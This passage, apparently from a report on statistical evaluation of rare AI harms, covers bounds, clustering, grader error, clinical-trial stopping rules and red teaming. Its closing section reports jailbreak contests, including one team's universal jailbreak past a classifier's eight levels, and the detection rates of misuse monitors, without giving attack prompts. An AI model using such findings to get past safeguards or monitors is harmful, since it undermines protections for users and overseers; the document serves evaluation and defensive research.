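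If the earlier evidence does not apply, the shorter test is much weaker than it looks. Suppose an update has introduced a fault that causes harm twice in 100,000 conversations, double the limit. The full test of 300,000 trials would miss the fault 0.25% of the time, but the shorter test of 100,000 trials would miss it 14% of the time.

A large body of old data can hide a harm that the test finds. Suppose a developer sees no harm in a million conversations with the old version, then one harmful conversation in 10,000 with the new one. Pooling the data gives an upper bound on the harm rate of about one in 213,000. The new data alone give an estimated rate of one in 10,000, with an upper bound of about one in 2,100. Before pooling, the developer should ask how likely the new result would be if the update had changed nothing. Here, based on the old data, the chance of seeing any harm in 10,000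 new conversations would be only about 1%.

One way to keep the old data from outweighing the new is to use a prior that allows for the possibility that the update broke something. If the developer gives that possibility a 10% chance and expects a broken version to have a harm rate of around one in 10,000, the single harmful conversation raises the chance to about 74%.

The 10% figure still needs a basis, and the record of past updates is a small sample. If a developer has made 20 updates and none raised the harm rate, the exact bound on the share of updates that do so is 14%. A million conversations with each version would not lower that bound, because the relevant trials are updates. The bound also assumes that the developer would have noticed a harmful update. Old data are more useful for harms that the update is unlikely to affect, and of very little use for harms that depend on a new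 ability, such as sending emails or spending a user's money.

### Trials that are not independent

All the calculations so far assume that trials are independent, but trials often share a user, a prompt template or a clinic's software. Statisticians call a group of related trials a cluster. They measure how similar the results within a cluster are with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if belonging to the same cluster makes no difference and 1 if all trials in a cluster have the same result. With m trials in each cluster, the design effect is:

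1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives an effective sample size. Suppose 12,000 users hold 25 conversations each, 300,000 in all, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 88,000 conversations. If none is harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the harm rate of about one in 29,000, instead of the one in 100,000 it would give if all the conversations were independent.

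Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate, because the design effect describes the variance of an average and the exact binomial bound requires a whole number of independent trials. A better method is a beta-binomial model, in which each user's harm rate is drawn from a beta distribution. For the same 12,000 users, it gives a bound of about one in 49,000. The shortcut's bound was too pessimistic here, though ignoring the clusters would have made the bound too optimistic by a factor of two. Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary exact bound alongside one from a model that accounts for clustering.

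Large clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size even when the correlation within them is tiny. If the 300,000 conversations come from 30 clinics with 10,000 each, a ρ of only 0.001 gives a design effect of 11. Adding clinics would help much more than collecting more conversations from the same ones. Repeating prompts has the same limitation. With 100 prompts and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1,000, however many times the tester repeats each prompt.

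Whether repeating prompts helps depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If 100 prompts produce 300,000 safe answers, the tester can put a tight bound on the harm rate for those prompts but still knows little about the next thousand prompts that users will write.

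The same work shows that two tests with similar average scores can have very different patterns of failure. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models scored about 83%. One set consists of word problems about tables, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table problem more consistently when it was repeated, but their results varied more from one table problem to another. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore use more questions for tasks like the table problems, and can learn more from repeating questions for tasks like the logic problems.

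Testers also need to count harms and trials in the same unit. Kaur examines a result that Anthropic published for its model Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts led to a response that Anthropic judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to such a response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of these were harmful. That figure matters most to users because they receive individual responses.

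A test that finds no harms does not help to estimate ρ, because there are no harms to examine for clustering. The tester has to use the value for a more common failure, such as mildly bad advice, and assume that the rare harm clusters similarly. That assumption could easily be wrong, because a harm that depends on one person's unusual situation may recur in most of that person's conversations and in nobody else's.

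### Mistakes by graders

A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful transcripts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. Suppose the true harm rate is one in 100,000, the sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is one in 10,000. A million transcripts contain ten harmful ones, of which the grader flags nine. It also flags about 100 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the transcripts it flags are harmful.

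If the tester counted all 109 reports as real harms, the estimated harm rate would be eleven times too high. Subtracting the expected 100 false reports would not give a reliable estimate, because their number varies by about ten from one sample to the next, which is more than the number of real harms found. The tester would also need about a million transcripts known to be harmless to measure the false-positive rate to within 10%. Having people read the 109 flagged transcripts is far easier.

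Reviewing the trials that a grader flags does not recover the harms it missed. If review confirms no harms in n trials, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n divided by the grader's sensitivity. For an upper bound of one in 100,000, a grader with 90% sensitivity raises the number of trials needed from 300,000 to about 333,000, and one with 50% sensitivity raises it to 600,000. This increase is small compared with the one from clustering, provided the tester knows the sensitivity.

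Measuring a grader's sensitivity requires harmful transcripts. If the grader flags all 30 harmful examples in a validation set, its sensitivity could still be as low as about 90%. If it flags all 300 in a larger set, the lower bound is 99%. A random sample of real conversations is almost useless for this when the harm is rare. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 would contain 0.01 harmful ones on average. Testers therefore have to collect or write harmful examples deliberately, and the grader may do better on those than on harms that nobody has thought of.

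Published error rates show that a practical grader can fall far short of these ideals. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation immediately after replying. With Claude Fable 5, the system flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger automated classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the true rate of harm were one in 100,000 conversations, a grader with 78% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 1,300 false reports for every real harm it caught.

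The system takes little enough computing to run on every conversation and gives each a priority score for human review, so it makes sense as a first filter, but it would need a stricter second check to count a very rare harm well. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it would not fall if both missed the same harm. If the second check caught 90% of the real harms that the first passed to it, the two together would catch about 70%, and establishing a bound of one in 100,000 would take about 427,000 trials.

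### Current guidance on evaluation statistics

AI developers took up these methods late. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who worked at Anthropic, complained that the literature on language model evaluations had largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing and planning experiments. Miller proposed treating test questions as a sample from a larger unseen population, and gave formulas for comparing models and choosing how many questions to use.

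Governments have since begun to write guidance. In early 2026, NIST asked for public comments on draft practices for automated benchmark tests, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The AAIMES Network, which includes nine countries and the European Union, gives similar advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends using a power analysis to judge whether a test has enough items, balancing the number of items and repeated trials against the budget, and checking automated graders against human judgments on a representative sample.

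This advice is sound for measuring what a model can do, which is the document's main purpose. The document does not cover red teaming or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and most tests for rare harms are of these kinds. For those tests, its advice on graders also needs to be supplemented, because a representative sample will contain almost none of the harms the grader has to recognise.

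The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. The paper also recommends that evaluators disclose how far people checked the automated grading. Both recommendations take little effort to follow, and a confidence interval is most informative when evaluators observe no harms, because a count of zero doesn't show whether they ran 50 trials or 500,000.

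Anthropic's guidance from November 2026 defines safety evaluations as tests of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, including how likely its response makes the harm and how severe the harm would be. These evaluations cover people who ask for something dangerous and people with innocent aims whose requests carry a risk, such as someone asking for the right dose of a drug. The two groups need separate exposures and separate bounds. If a test contains 290,000 requests from the first group and 10,000 from the second, a clean result gives a bound of one in 100,000 for the whole mixture but only about one in 3,300 for the second group.

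Anthropic stresses that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) draws on experience in biochemistry to argue that a model's ability to spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol does not show that it can help someone fix a failed experiment. Kaur similarly argues that a test that finds no harm puts no upper bound on the harm rate in real use without an assumption linking the test's mix of inputs to the mix in real use.

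Researchers have also found ways to make evaluations much smaller, but these do not help with rare harms. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and found that about ten well-chosen questions could stand in for several full benchmarks, cutting the cost by 97–99%. The method works because a model's answers to some questions predict its answers to others. Ten questions can be enough to estimate an average score, but they are very unlikely to trigger a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. The study also found that safety benchmarks overlap heavily, so adding up their questions overstates how much independent evidence a developer has.

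Kaur's reporting template would expose many of these problems. For each type of harm, a developer would state what counts as one trial, how many trials it ran, how many were harmful, how many responses it sampled per prompt and how similar results within a cluster were. The developer would also give the upper bound with and without a correction for clustering. Developers already have nearly all of this information when they finish a test. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful events and trials, and none that gave enough information about clustering to interpret the result.

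## Rules for stopping a test early

A test of 300,000 conversations can take weeks, and a harmful system could hurt people throughout that time if the results are examined only at the end. Clinical trials address the same problem with interim analyses, which examine the results before the planned end. The Swedish trial of AI in mammography, for example, had a safety analysis partway through. A stopping rule, fixed in advance, specifies which interim results end the test.

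Checking results repeatedly during a test makes false alarms much more common unless the stopping rule accounts for the extra checks. For example, a developer might compare two versions of a system that are in fact equally safe. The usual measure is the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the versions were equally safe. A developer who checks once, at the end, and reacts to any p-value below 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five equally spaced checks, stopping the first time the p-value falls below 0.05, the chance rises to 14.2%, according to *Lecture 4* (2023) from a University of Washington course on clinical trials. It is 24.8% with twenty checks and approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely. The measured difference fluctuates widely while data are scarce, and a developer who stops when it is large won't see it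 shrink as more data arrive.

### Boundaries for planned looks

The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at 5%. The table shows the p-value that would stop a trial at each of five equally spaced looks, from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*.

| Rule | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
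| Pocock | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0085 | 0.0228 | 0.0417 |
| Haybittle-Peto | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Stuart Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's rule starts with a threshold so high that stopping at the first look is almost impossible, then lowers it at each later look. Their threshold for the z-score (the observed difference divided by its standard error) at look *i* is proportional to 1/√*i*, so it falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the fifth, close to the 1.96 that a single test would use. The Haybittle-Peto rule is the simplest, but it lets the overall false-positive rate rise slightly above 5%.

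Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early but sets a stricter threshold at the end, when a p-value of 0.03 no longer counts as significant. It also requires more people. In one of the University of Washington examples, a trial that needs 165 patients per group without interim looks needs 168 with four O'Brien-Fleming looks and 195 with four Pocock looks. Pocock now recommends against his own rule. The choice of rule can change whether a trial continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* applied both kinds of boundary to data from a study of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At the second look, the Pocock version would have ended the study for futility, meaning it had little chance of showing a benefit, while the O'Brien-Fleming version would have let it continue.

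These rules assume equally spaced looks, which real trials rarely manage. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed treating the permitted false alarms as a budget, and fixing in advance only how fast the trial may spend it. This is called alpha spending, after the symbol for the false-alarm rate. If *t* is the fraction of the planned information collected so far, and the budget is 2.5% for a benefit, a common choice allows cumulative spending of:

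α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a trial that plans to continue until 200 patients have died, a first look after 58 deaths gives *t* = 0.29. By then the trial may have spent only 0.003%, so the z-score must reach 4.00. After 110 deaths it may have spent 0.25%, and the boundary is 2.81. At the end the boundary is 1.97. The timing of the looks can change without breaking the guarantee, as long as nobody schedules a look because the results seem interesting.

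Information here is measured by the number of deaths, not the number of patients. Similarly, when testers compare two AI systems on a rare harm, most of the information comes from the harms that occur. If they expect eight harms in a trial and check the results five times, the checks will be only one or two harms apart, and the normal approximation behind the published thresholds will be poor. The testers then have to calculate exact probabilities from the counts.

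### Harm, benefit and the monitoring committee

In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that regulators had approved because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. Some doctors thought it unethical to withhold the drugs from heart attack survivors, and the investigators proposed to test only for benefit. The trial's monitoring committee added a boundary for stopping the trial if the drugs appeared harmful. By April 1989, 35 of the 48 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests had occurred among patients taking the drugs. The z-score for harm was 3.22, past the boundary of 2.97, and the committee stopped testing two of the three drugs.

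When the trial went on with the third drug, the committee allowed a 5% chance of falsely finding harm but only a 2.5% chance of falsely finding benefit. The boundary for harm was looser because evidence of benefit must convince doctors to change how they treat everyone, while evidence of harm only has to justify exposing no more people to the drug. However, a looser boundary makes more good products fail. The argument for it is also weaker for offline tests of an AI system, which endanger nobody. There the tester can usually finish the test and get a better estimate, and should save the looser boundary for stages with real users.

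A data monitoring committee usually has three to nine outside experts, including physicians, one or two statisticians and often an ethicist. It sees the results for each trial group, which are hidden from the investigators. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, recommend that only the committee and its statistician see interim results, and that the committee pass on only its recommendation. The sponsor makes the final decision but almost always follows the committee's advice.

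The heart trial's committee at first chose not to know which group was taking the drugs. In September 1988 it saw 19 events in one group and 3 in the other, though the groups were almost equal in size, and let the trial continue. No stopping boundary was in force yet, but the difference would have crossed one, according to calculations in the University of Washington lecture. The lecture concludes that committees should always know which group is receiving the treatment.

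Ciolino and colleagues want committees to treat stopping boundaries as guidelines, because the tolerable level of harm depends on the benefit. In their example, a trial of atabecestat, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, planned for 1,650 participants but stopped after 557 because the drug's expected benefit could not justify the serious rises in liver enzymes. A committee may also find that events are too rare to answer the research question. In a trial of drugs against blood clots in people with Covid-19, 3 of 558 participants had a clot, and the committee recommended ending the trial.

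This flexibility is reasonable when a committee wants to stop sooner than the rule requires, but if the committee continues past a harm boundary, the trial will miss more harms than it was designed to. An AI developer that sets up such a committee should therefore require written reasons for continuing and should not fill it with people responsible for the launch date.

### A decision after every trial

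Waiting for a scheduled look makes little sense when a computer can update the count after each conversation. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which manufacturers used for quality control during the Second World War, allows a decision at any point. The tester names an acceptable harm rate, p₀, and an unacceptable one, p₁. After k harms in n trials, the likelihood ratio says how many times more probable the results are at the unacceptable rate:

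LR = (p₁/p₀)^k × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^(n − k)

Let p₀ be 1 in 10,000 and p₁ be 5 in 10,000. Each harm then multiplies the ratio by 5, and each harmless trial multiplies it by about 0.9996. With 5% false alarms and 10% missed harms, Wald's boundaries are:

Stop for harm if LR ≥ 0.90/0.05 = 18

Pass if LR ≤ 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105

If no harm occurs, the ratio falls to 0.105 after about 5,630 trials and the system passes. A single harm cannot stop the test because it raises the ratio to at most 5. Two harms would raise it to 25, but each harmless trial lowers it, so the second harm stops the test only if it occurs within about the first 820 trials.

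| Harms so far | Stops for harm if the latest came by trial | Passes at trial, if no more occur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5,630 |
| 1 | never | 9,650 |
| 2 | 820 | 13,670 |
| 3 | 4,850 | 17,690 |
| 4 | 8,870 | 21,720 |

A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 13,360 trials and allows up to three harms. When the true rate is 1 in 10,000, Wald's test needs about 8,700 trials on average, and 57% of systems with that rate pass at the earliest opportunity. The actual false-alarm rate is closer to 3% than 5%, because a harm usually pushes the likelihood ratio well past the threshold of 18.

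Clinical trials have seldom used the method. The test always ends eventually, but it can run much longer than a fixed test if the truth lies between the two hypotheses. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* overstates this problem when it suggests that the method may be little used because the test must go on forever in that case. Anyone with a limited budget should set a maximum length for the test.

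Passing does not prove that the harm rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower. After 5,630 trials without harm, the 95% upper bound is about 5.3 in 10,000, slightly above the rate the test was designed to detect. The bound is this high because the design accepted a 10% chance of passing a system with that rate. A system with twice the acceptable rate passes about 77% of the time, and one with three times the rate passes about 44% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would still take 30,000 trials without harm, the same number as with a fixed sample.

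Stopping for harm also gives a biased estimate of the rate. If the second harm comes at trial 800, dividing 2 by 800 gives 25 in 10,000, even if the true rate is 5 in 10,000. The same bias affects trials that stop for benefit. In a simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the true effect was 0.35, but the average estimate from trials that reached significance was 0.53. A developer that stops a live test can still run more offline trials to find out how bad the problem is.

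### Small groups and Bayesian rules

The first trials of a new drug often use a rule that requires no statistical calculations. In the traditional "3+3" design, three patients receive a dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more receive the same dose, and the dose rises only if none of them has a serious side effect. If two or more patients have serious side effects at the same dose, the dose is not raised further.

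The rule allows a higher dose only 17% of the time when the current dose seriously harms half of patients, and 91% of the time when it harms 10%. These rates are reasonable for finding a tolerable dose of a toxic drug. For a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, the rule would prevent an increase about once in eight million attempts. A developer that admits three users, then six, then twelve, and waits for complaints is running the same kind of test, which can reveal only common failures.

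Bayesian rules use the probability that the harm rate is above a set limit, given a prior and the results so far. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, and the prior is a beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 10,000. Before any testing, there is then a 37% chance that the rate is above the limit. If the developer stops once the chance reaches 90%, one harm is never enough to stop the test. The second harm stops it if it comes within about 1,020 trials, and the third if it comes within about 7,450. If the developer passes the system once the chance falls below 5%, a system that causes no harms passes after about 20,000 trials.

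The prior strongly affects when the rule can stop a test. With b = 100,000, which expresses strong confidence in the system, the same rule could not stop the test before the fourteenth harm. A developer that chooses its own prior could in effect disable the rule.

Bayesian methods are only partly immune to repeated looks at the data, despite their reputation. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) explains that the posterior probability does not depend on why the tester stopped, but the frequency of false alarms does, unless the prior and the hypotheses meet certain conditions. In the example above, a system whose rate is exactly at the limit would eventually set off the 90% alarm if monitoring never ended. Patra and Jha recommend simulating a Bayesian design to find its error rates before using it, which takes an AI developer almost no effort.

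### The rotavirus vaccines

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea and kills about 215,000 children under five a year, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*. The United States licensed the first vaccine against it, RotaShield, in 1998. Doctors then reported cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The condition can be fatal if untreated. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

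The vaccine caused about one extra case per 10,000 infants, but the trials before licensing had shown no association. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008) point out in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* that most new vaccines are tested for safety in 5,000 to 10,000 people. Among 5,000 vaccinated infants, the chance of even one extra case would have been 39%, and nobody could have distinguished it from the cases that occur without any vaccine.

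The pharmaceutical company Merck had its own rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, in mid-stage trials at the time. Merck designed the next trial around this one harm. Infants received either the vaccine or a placebo, and staff contacted parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose. A panel that did not know which infants had received the vaccine reviewed every suspected case. The monitoring committee then learned which group each confirmed case belonged to and plotted it against boundaries set in advance.

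The trial had one stopping boundary for the 42 days after any dose and another for the first 7 days, when most of RotaShield's cases had occurred. Either was crossed if the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk, the rate with the vaccine divided by the rate without it, lay wholly above 1. For the 42-day period, six cases in the vaccine group and none in the placebo group would have been enough, because if each case were equally likely to occur in either group, all six would occur in the vaccine group only once in 64 times. Merck did not correct for repeated looks, so that the trial would stop sooner if the vaccine was dangerous. In simulations, the chance of stopping the trial of a harmless vaccine was only 6%. Uncorrected looks added fewer false alarms here than in the five-look example because there were few cases, and exact tests on small counts produce fewer false alarms than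 their nominal rate. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk would have stopped the trial 85% to 91% of the time.

To succeed, the trial also had to show at the end that the upper limit of the relative risk was no more than 10. With 60,000 infants, the planners expected about eight cases if the vaccine was harmless, and a four-four split would just have met the condition. If the data fell short, the trial would add 10,000 infants at a time, up to 100,000. This happened at 60,000, and the trial ended with about 70,000. A fixed design would have needed about 85,000.

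Timo Vesikari and colleagues published the result in 2006. Within 42 days of a dose, the vaccine group had six cases and the placebo group had five. After adjustment for the interim looks, the relative risk was 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 6.4. Over a year, the vaccine group had 12 cases and the placebo group had 15.

*Childhood Intussusception*, a literature review, says that the large trials of RotaTeq and its competitor Rotarix excluded a risk like RotaShield's. For RotaTeq, the confidence interval alone does not support that. About 14 infants in 100,000 would have had intussusception during the follow-up periods without the vaccine, so the interval's upper limit, a relative risk of 6.4, would mean about 75 extra cases per 100,000, more than seven times RotaShield's excess. The better evidence is that the trial never crossed its stopping boundaries, especially the one for the first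 week, whereas a vaccine like RotaShield very probably would have.

After licensing, studies in several countries did find a smaller risk of one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants with both vaccines, though some estimates ran as high as six. At one or two per 100,000, the trial's 35,000 vaccinated infants would have had less than one extra case. Pooling trials does not help much. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants*, combined 25 trials with 104,647 vaccinated participants and found no increased risk, but even that many infants would have had only one or two extra cases. Trials of newer rotavirus vaccines enrol about 7,000 infants, and according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, only surveillance after approval can detect a risk this small.

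The trial still made a repeat of the RotaShield disaster unlikely, as intended, and the remaining risk was small compared with the deaths from rotavirus. But it worked only because the earlier vaccine had shown which harm to look for and when. A rare harm that nobody had specified in advance would not have triggered the trial's stopping boundaries.

### Surveillance after approval

Heyse and colleagues describe two studies that continued to check RotaTeq after approval, with about 44,000 and 90,000 participants, and compared each new case with a boundary. Wald's test is awkward for this work because it requires a single unacceptable rate. If the tester names five times the normal rate and the vaccine merely doubles it, the test may pass the vaccine. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, to avoid that choice. It uses whichever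 raised rate fits the data best. If c is the number of cases so far and μ is the number expected from the background rate, then whenever c is larger than μ the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is:

c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

If six cases occur where two were expected, the natural log of the likelihood ratio is 2.59, so the data are about 13 times as probable at triple the background rate as at the background rate. Picking the best-fitting rate after seeing the data makes an alarm more likely, so the surveillance team calculates a threshold that keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5% over a planned maximum period.

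The method depends on knowing the background rate. If the team should have expected four cases, not two, the ratio for the same six cases falls from 13 to about 1.5. An AI developer could take the expected number from the previous version of its system, but would have to check that users and graders had not changed in the meantime. (What to do with a released model once an alarm sounds is a separate question.)

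### Betting against a hypothesis

All the rules so far that guarantee a false-alarm rate require some plan for the looks, or a pair of rates to compare. E-processes give the guarantee with no plan at all. Patra and Jha explain them as gambling. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against a hypothesis, such as "the harm rate is at most 1 in 10,000", in a game that is fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis is true. The bettor's wealth is the measure of evidence. Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone can make the bettor rich:

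P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α at 5%, the threshold is 20. The inequality holds because no quitting strategy can raise bettors' average wealth above the one unit each started with. If many bettors each planned to quit on reaching 20 units, and more than one in twenty reached it, those winners alone would push the average above one.

Wald's likelihood ratio is such a bet. Each harm multiplies the bettor's wealth by 5, and each harmless trial reduces it by 0.04%. With a threshold of 20 instead of 18, the second harm ends the test if it occurs within about the first 560 trials, and the third if it occurs within about the first 4,580. The developer may check the results after every conversation, and pause or extend the test, without raising the probability of a false alarm above 5%.

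A bettor can also try to show that a system is safe by betting against the hypothesis that its harm rate is 5 in 10,000 or more. Reversing the previous bet takes about 7,490 clean trials to reach 20, and the bettor can still recover if a harm occurs. Staking everything on there being no harm at all takes 6,000 clean trials, the same number as the rule of three, but a single harm leaves the bettor with nothing to bet.

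In a simulation by Patra and Jha, a school district tests a reading app that has no effect and looks at the results up to 100 times. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave false alarms in 37.6% of runs, compared with 2.2% for an e-process. But the e-process was also less likely to detect a small real effect. By the time each group had 200 pupils, it had detected the effect in 21% of runs, while a single test planned for that sample size would have detected it in 52%. A developer that knows it will look at the results five times should therefore use stopping boundaries set in advance, and keep e-processes for tests whose length or schedule it cannot predict.

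E-processes also suit testing in stages, because wealth carries over from one stage to the next. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a drug-approval protocol that uses this property, in which the regulator multiplies the evidence from successive trials until the product crosses a threshold. If wealth reached 4 units in silent mode and grew fivefold in supervised use, it would reach 20. Both stages would have to test the same claim about the same system, though, and a harm rate means something different once nurses are correcting drafts.

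### Auditors who choose their next question

People who test AI systems rarely draw cases at random. When they find a weakness, they test it further, often using only 10 to 50 cases in all. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) ask what such a search can prove. They compare two hypotheses. The first, about the model, is that every subgroup of inputs above a certain size, such as 5% of all inputs, meets a minimum score. The second, about the auditor, is that the auditor's search method will settle on a failing subgroup within a set number of trials.

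Evidence against the model's hypothesis means that the auditor has found a failure, while evidence against the auditor's hypothesis means only that the system has passed this particular audit. Zhou and colleagues prove three results about the pair.

- If the auditor's method is certain to find a failing subgroup eventually whenever one exists, then, as the budget grows, exactly one of the hypotheses is true. Passing the audit then does show that no subgroup of the stated size fails.
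- No valid test can reject the auditor's hypothesis before the budget runs out with more power than its false-alarm rate. Up to that point, an auditor who is about to succeed and one who never will can have identical records.
- The tester can run both tests at the 5% level without a correction, because the two hypotheses cannot both be true.

The tests are bets. If the minimum accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets that a subgroup's accuracy is only 50%, each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 3.3 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.59. If the subgroup's accuracy is 50%, wealth typically reaches 20 after about nine answers. The best-performing version in the experiments adjusted its bet as answers came in. It also spread its stake over many possible starting points, since an auditor may need a while to find the weak spot.

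In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 graduate-level science questions to simulate a model that did badly at chemistry. An auditor told in advance where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 questions, which is the basis for the claim that as few as 20 observations can support a conclusion. An automated auditor that learned from each result found the weakness more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans, which often passed the faulty model. Zhou and colleagues call these passes mathematically correct, since the model did pass those audits, but warn that readers could mistake them for proof that the system is robust.

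They also audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from hospital notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category, and 11 of its 28 categories fell below the threshold of 83%. The learning auditor was not given the categories but still concentrated on the weak ones.

Twenty observations were enough because the failures were large and common within a sizeable subgroup. If the limit were instead one harm in 10,000 and a subgroup had five in 10,000, the matching bet would take about 7,400 trials on average, even if the auditor started with the right subgroup. A harm that occurs once in a million uses may not count as a failure in this framework. Even if every case fell within a single subgroup containing 5% of inputs, that subgroup's harm rate would be only one in 50,000, and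 its score would be 99.998%.

Testers can choose a size much smaller than 5% and the proofs still hold, but the search then becomes the hard part. Suppose one input in 100,000 is of a dangerous kind and the system responds harmfully to a tenth of those, so the overall harm rate is one in a million. An auditor who knew what such inputs looked like could write 29 of them and have a 95% chance of seeing the harm. Sampling ordinary traffic instead would take about 300,000 inputs for the same chance of drawing even one dangerous input, and the system would probably answer that one safely.

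## What red teaming can show about rare harms

Writing 29 dangerous inputs takes far less work than waiting for one to turn up in ordinary traffic, and this saving is the main reason for red teaming. A red team is much more likely to find a failure than a tester who samples ordinary use, but its results do not give a harm rate for the released system. That rate depends on two things for each kind of input:

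harm rate = Σ (share of conversations with that kind of input) × (chance that it leads to harm)

Red teamers can estimate the chance of harm for the inputs they try, but not how common those inputs are. Suppose a team finds a kind of request that gets a harmful answer 40% of the time. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, one in 2,500 will get a harmful answer. If only one in ten million does, the rate is one in 25 million.

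Developers therefore often need both red teaming and tests on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter that screens conversations for dangerous content. Red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past it, which tested how well it resisted determined attackers. The developers also estimated how often it would interfere with users by running it in silent mode on real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of that traffic.

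A red team's failure to find harm is hard to interpret because the team may have looked in the wrong places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that risks may be high even when a red team finds none, especially if the team had little access or few resources.

### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* lists several forms of red teaming, including those done by subject experts, crowds and language models. Experts are most useful where only a specialist can recognise a dangerous answer. A biologist, for example, can tell a workable laboratory method from a convincing but useless one. But experts are scarce, and a small team may share habits and blind spots.

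Members of the public bring more varied knowledge to red teaming than in-house teams do. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes public exercises meant to make up for in-house teams whose members may be too alike and may look only for harms the developer has already named. One exercise, held with NIST's ARIA pilot, enrolled 457 people and was open to any adult living in the United States. Another tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region, where a team working only in English would have missed a great deal.

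Prizes can also attract many people to one hard problem. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a February 2025 contest in which 339 participants looked for jailbreaks, ways of getting past a model's safeguards, over more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams won money, and one of them passed all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak.

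Automated attackers are good at trying many variations. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared people and programs on the same challenges and found that the programs usually succeeded more often, though people sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) concludes that automated red teaming finds weaknesses that manual and fixed tests miss, particularly across languages, in long conversations and in systems that handle images or sound as well as text.

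All three forms depend on what the red team is asked to find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks using the same attacking model with different instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm than when they did not. These two comparisons rest on only five instruction templates, which also differed in other ways.

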